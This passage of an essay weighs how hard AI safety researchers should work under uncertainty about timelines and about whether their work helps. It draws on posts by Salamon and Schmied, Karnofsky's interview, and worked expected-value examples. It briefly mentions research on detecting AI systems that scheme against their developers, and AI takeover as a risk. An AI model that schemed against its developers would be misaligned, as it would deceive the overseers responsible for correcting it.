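If p is the chance that timelines are short, the two options have equal expected value when 5p + 2(1 − p) = 50(1 − p), which gives p = 48/53, or about 91%. The student thought it would be worrying to be this confident about anything so uncertain.

The student had made the numbers up and told readers to try their own. The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 50 given to slower investment in the medium case. If that value is 10 instead, slower investment still wins at even odds, by 5 to 3.5, but the break-even chance of short timelines drops to 8/13, or about 62%. Many people in AI safety could reasonably be that confident of short timelines.

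The student also advised readers to diversify their skills rather than commit fully to one timeline. This doesn't follow from the post's numbers, in which every hour moved from investing to sprinting loses value on average. The advice would need diminishing returns to hold. If impact grew with the square root of effort, the best plan at even odds would put about 2% of her effort into the sprint with the original numbers, and about 33% if the 50 were changed to 10. The student pointed out that the world should have people betting on different timelines. That is a good argument for variety across the field, but the field can get that variety from people who each commit fully to a different bet.

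The post ends by recommending decisions that are good enough across the range of plausible futures. By its own numbers, this favours the sprint, which is worth at least 2 whatever happens, while the slower path might be worth nothing. But the post also recommends choosing the option with the best average. A reader has to choose between the two recommendations, and the post doesn't acknowledge that they conflict.

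The short case might leave very little time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the engineer started her weekend test in early December 2026, she would finish it at the end of January 2028, while a full-time test would be over by the end of February 2027. The student would probably still be at university in March 2028.

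OpenAI might miss its target, and even if it reaches it, human researchers might still have useful work to do. OpenAI says people there still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, humans had stepped in at least once on more than half of the tasks that its agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents can increasingly reproduce papers for the engineer, so by 120 hours she might also want to test whether she can choose a worthwhile experiment and spot an agent's mistakes.

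## Does working at full speed make it harder to notice a mistake?

Several readers told Salamon that a slower driver sees more. That didn't matter on her empty road, but it could matter a great deal in AI safety, where someone might work for years on a project that is making things worse. Elias Schmied (2026) suggests in *A simple argument for trying less hard* that people in this position put in less effort so that they can judge their own work better.

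A footnote in Schmied's post lists one of Salamon's later posts, *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), as one of the closest things to its argument, but Schmied doesn't present the argument as a reply to her half-speed essay. By "trying hard", Schmied means working very hard, pushing oneself to the brink and being intensely goal-directed. Salamon never asked anyone to push themselves to the brink, but a person working at full speed may well be intensely goal-directed, so the argument bears on her advice.

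### Schmied's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. People in AI safety face a lot of sign uncertainty, which means that they don't know whether their work does good or harm on balance.
2. They therefore need to watch their own reasoning carefully, to avoid doing harm on average.
3. Trying hard distorts that reasoning. It makes people more likely to argue themselves into the conclusion they want, and it leaves them less time and attention for reflection.
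4. So, other things being equal, they should try less hard.

Schmied lists many ways safety work could backfire, but doubts several of them. Work that achieves too little could give people a false sense of security. Preventing an AI takeover could make a takeover by a group of humans more likely, which might be worse. Safety work can also speed up AI progress, and Schmied notes that safety work contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of three leading AI companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

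The post also quotes a 2025 interview with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, the host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether people could now be about 60% confident that a well-defined safety project would help, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky said, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49." He thought even research into detecting AI systems that scheme against their developers could do harm if it drew people towards a method that fails and away from one that would have worked.

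Karnofsky was talking about effects on the whole future, over billions of years. Wiblin thought 60/40 odds were fair over only the next 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky largely agreed that such odds are more reasonable for smaller aims. He also called AI safety a great cause and said he was excited to work in it, so he evidently doesn't think near-even odds are a reason to stop.

### What the odds imply

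Suppose that each unit of effort does one unit of good with probability p and one unit of harm otherwise. The expected value of an amount of effort e is then

p × e − (1 − p) × e = (2p − 1) × e.

At 60/40, an hour of work is worth a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to help, and at 51/49 it is worth a fiftieth. But full effort is still best whenever p is above one half, and no effort is best when it is below. As in the community builder's case, uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms is not, alone, a reason to work at half effort.

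Schmied's case therefore depends on the claim that effort affects judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher working at full effort would notice a harmful project 20% of the time, before it did any damage, and that at 70% effort she would notice it 70% of the time. If there is a 60% chance that her project is good, the two plans are worth:

- Full effort: 1 × (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.28
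- 70% effort: 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.34

She gives up 30% of the good she might do, but she avoids much more of the harm. The next table gives the results for other odds.

| Chance that the project is good | Value of full effort | Value of 70% effort |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Full effort is better once the chance is above about 66%. This fits Schmied's view that the argument applies most strongly to people trying to improve the long-term future, and much less to someone in global health who cares about people's welfare in the near term.

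The result also depends heavily on the invented rates. With a 60% chance that the project is good, the two plans would be equally valuable if the researcher noticed 34% of harmful projects at full effort instead of 20%. With more time for doubts, she might also drop a good project by mistake. Full effort would be better again if she did that more than about 13% of the time at 70% effort and never at full effort. This could easily happen, since the community builder later stopped fully endorsing two of the criticisms behind their doubts.

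### Does effort distort judgement?

Schmied offers little evidence that working at full speed makes mistakes harder to notice. Schmied claims that the harder people push towards a goal, the more they bend the evidence to justify it. A footnote calls this "well-known in psychology" but cites no study, and adds that an AI model, Opus 4.8, wrote the sentence. Psychologists have found that people reason towards conclusions they like, but that doesn't show that they do it more when they work harder.

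Schmied also appeals to active inference, a theory in neuroscience that treats beliefs and desires as two kinds of expectation about the world. If wanting a project to succeed changes how a person sees it at this basic level, resolving to be objective may not be enough to correct for it. Schmied admits this is rather speculative. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that wanting and believing are easy to tell apart, since beliefs are about what is already true and wants are about what isn't. Even if the theory is right, it concerns how much a person wants a result, and someone working on a project three days a week can want it to succeed just as badly as someone working full-time.

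Salamon wrote in a comment under her 2022 post that she had heard that con artists deliberately rush their victims and that researchers had found people more prone to most biases when rushed. Both claims are second-hand, and being rushed is different from working hard, since a proofreader can concentrate fully without hurrying.

A commenter, Michael, thought Schmied's argument was correct but "trying less hard" might be the wrong name for its conclusion, because reflecting on one's course of action can also be a way of trying hard. Salamon would presumably agree, since full speed in her sense includes testing a plan and deciding about it. Schmied replied that consciously trying to be objective may not have the same effect as trying less hard, but was unhappy with the post's framing and thought it should have been clearer about the mechanisms.

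So it matters whether the distortion wears off when someone stops to think. Suppose the researcher works at full effort for four and a half days a week and spends the other half-day asking whether her project does harm. If this raises her chance of noticing a harmful project to 60%, the plan is worth 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.40, which is better than either of the others. If she is still biased during that half-day and notices only 30% of harmful projects, the plan is worth 0.29, and she would do better to work at 70% effort. She could also ask a colleague with less at stake to judge whether the project does harm.

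Another commenter, Toby, suspected that the group's judgement is what matters. In a court, the prosecution and the defence each argue for a conclusion they were given in advance, and the better case is supposed to win. Schmied doubted that AI safety works like this. A business that misjudges its market may fail, but nobody gets direct feedback about their effect on the long-term future. Schmied also guessed that the most influential people tend to be among those who work hardest, in which case their distortions would spread.

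### Too busy to ask

Hard work can also leave people no time to question what they are doing, even if their judgement is as good as ever. A 2026 forum post describes this among fellows on short research programmes in AI safety and governance, where newcomers work on a project under a mentor. After speaking one-to-one with roughly 75 fellows from five programmes, its author came to think that a large fraction could not explain, step by step, even one way AI might cause a catastrophe. The author argues that a chemist can do good work without knowing why chemistry matters, but that AI safety researchers who can't say why the problem is hard also can't tell whether their project helps.

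The author mostly blames the way the programmes work. They last 8 to 12 weeks, barely long enough to get a project going. Mentors usually want help with their own research, and a finished paper helps more in a job application than a better understanding of the problem. It is also embarrassing to tell the other fellows that you don't know why advanced AI would be dangerous.

The post recommends that fellows write down their own account of the danger without looking anything up, and note where they get stuck. They could also spend perhaps five hours a week studying one senior researcher until they can predict that person's views on a new question. By the end of the programme, they should be able to explain one route to catastrophe to an intelligent outsider. Five hours is an eighth of a 40-hour week, so a fellow could still work on the project at full speed the rest of the time.

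The author accepts that people may learn to understand the problem best by doing research and hitting dead ends, and concludes only that the programmes need a better balance. The evidence is also thin. It comes from career chats, research feedback and casual talk rather than a survey, and the author doesn't say how many fellows were confused. The author also knew fewer technical researchers than governance researchers, and admits to projecting because they have the same problem themselves.

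### Salamon on emergencies

Salamon's 2022 post is about people who put parts of their lives on hold because they regard AI risk as an emergency. She thinks whether this makes sense depends on how soon the emergency will come and how well people know what to do about it.

People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, giving up exercise or calling in favours from friends, but they will be able to do less later. Skipping a night's sleep might make sense for someone who needs results in the next five hours, but not for someone who needs them over the next year.

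Knowing what to do can also justify a sacrifice. If a woman will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage, it may be worth working very long hours at a mind-numbing job, because she knows the money will solve the problem. Someone who doesn't know how to solve a problem should usually protect her general abilities, since they are more likely to be useful than whatever she would trade them for.

In 2022, Salamon would not have been very surprised if the period of highest risk from AI were a couple of years away or more than thirty. But her advice depended more on her belief that people poorly understood how to make AI safe. She thought that many of those who were burning themselves out might contribute at least as much, even within five years, if they built up general strengths instead, including scientific knowledge, honesty, friendship and practice at finishing projects of any kind. She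 still wanted people to do the obvious safety research and was glad to see them push their limits on work that excited them.

OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher may now give people more reason to work harder at the expense of what they can do later. People may also have a better idea of which work to do. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky listed 39 projects he would like to see and said that safety researchers can now often tell whether they have solved the problem they were working on. But they also need to know whether solving it makes the world safer, and he thought that was only somewhat clearer than it had been ten years earlier.

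In the comments, Salamon wrote that in about 2016 she very much wanted to try to have a child, but decided she probably shouldn't because she thought AI timelines were short and that she could contribute to safety. She examined her feelings about waiting and consulted people around her, most of whom thought the decision was sound, both then and a few years later. Even so, she ended up in "a sort of bleached out depression". She found it hard to care about anything, and easier to just look as though she was trying.

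Other things may have contributed to Salamon's depression, and one person's experience can't show how common this is. But it suggests that a sacrifice made in order to work at full speed can leave someone working at something like half-speed. Neither Salamon nor the people she consulted noticed the problem for years.

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, defended long hours in the comments, though with little confidence. He thought some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. Such a person might do the most good on average by trying 60 hours and leaving the field if they burn out, especially if work done now is worth much more than work done later.

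Sixty hours a week for a year is as much work as 35 hours a week for about 21 months. If someone would burn out after that year but could keep up 35 hours indefinitely, the long hours are better only if the value of doing the work falls by more than about 58% each year. This leaves out any improvement in the person's skills, which would favour the shorter week. It also assumes they can find useful work at 35 hours a week, which Shlegeris doubted.

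Salamon said she would agree with him if AI safety depended on a single engineering project that would be over in a year or two. She thought it depended on many projects, that a newcomer could expect to be more productive in two years, and that someone who narrowly misses being hired can do something useful elsewhere. She also thought the field needed people who notice when their work has stopped making sense. Apart from short sprints, she expected people averaging 35 hours a week to do this better than people averaging 60. She gave reasons but no data. In 2009 she had told herself that she would need to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, after which she would be a negligible part of the effort, but thirteen years later she thought her part was still not negligible.

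Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, loved Salamon's post but thought it pushed too far in one direction. He objected to treating AI and daily life as separate "magisteria", or domains, because parents want their children to live long and happy lives, and reducing the risk from AI is part of looking after them. He also thought many people need almost the opposite advice because they ask too little of themselves. Salamon agreed that many people underestimate what they can do and don't try difficult or frightening things often enough, and added that these are often the same people who burn themselves out. Her account of putting off having a child moved Bensinger towards her view on that question.

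### Do Salamon's two posts conflict?

In 2016, Salamon worried about people who hold back effort because they can't decide, and in 2022 about people who use up their health, friendships and curiosity. Her two pieces of advice are compatible, since someone can work at full speed for 35 hours a week or half-do a job for 60.

The half-speed essay and the post on emergencies can lead a reader to different conclusions. Suppose a researcher has begun to doubt her project and has started going home at five. The half-speed essay may make her suspect that she is drifting and set a date to decide whether to continue, while the post on emergencies may make her think that her free evenings will let her see that the project is a mistake. She could set the date and keep the evenings, provided that she works properly until five.

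A checkpoint mainly tests for problems that a person thought of in advance, so she may also need other ways to notice mistakes. The software engineer who tries to reproduce a published result within 120 hours will find out whether she can do the work, but not whether it brings dangerous AI closer. She is more likely to learn that by reading outside her project or talking to a friend who disagrees with her, if she still has time for either.
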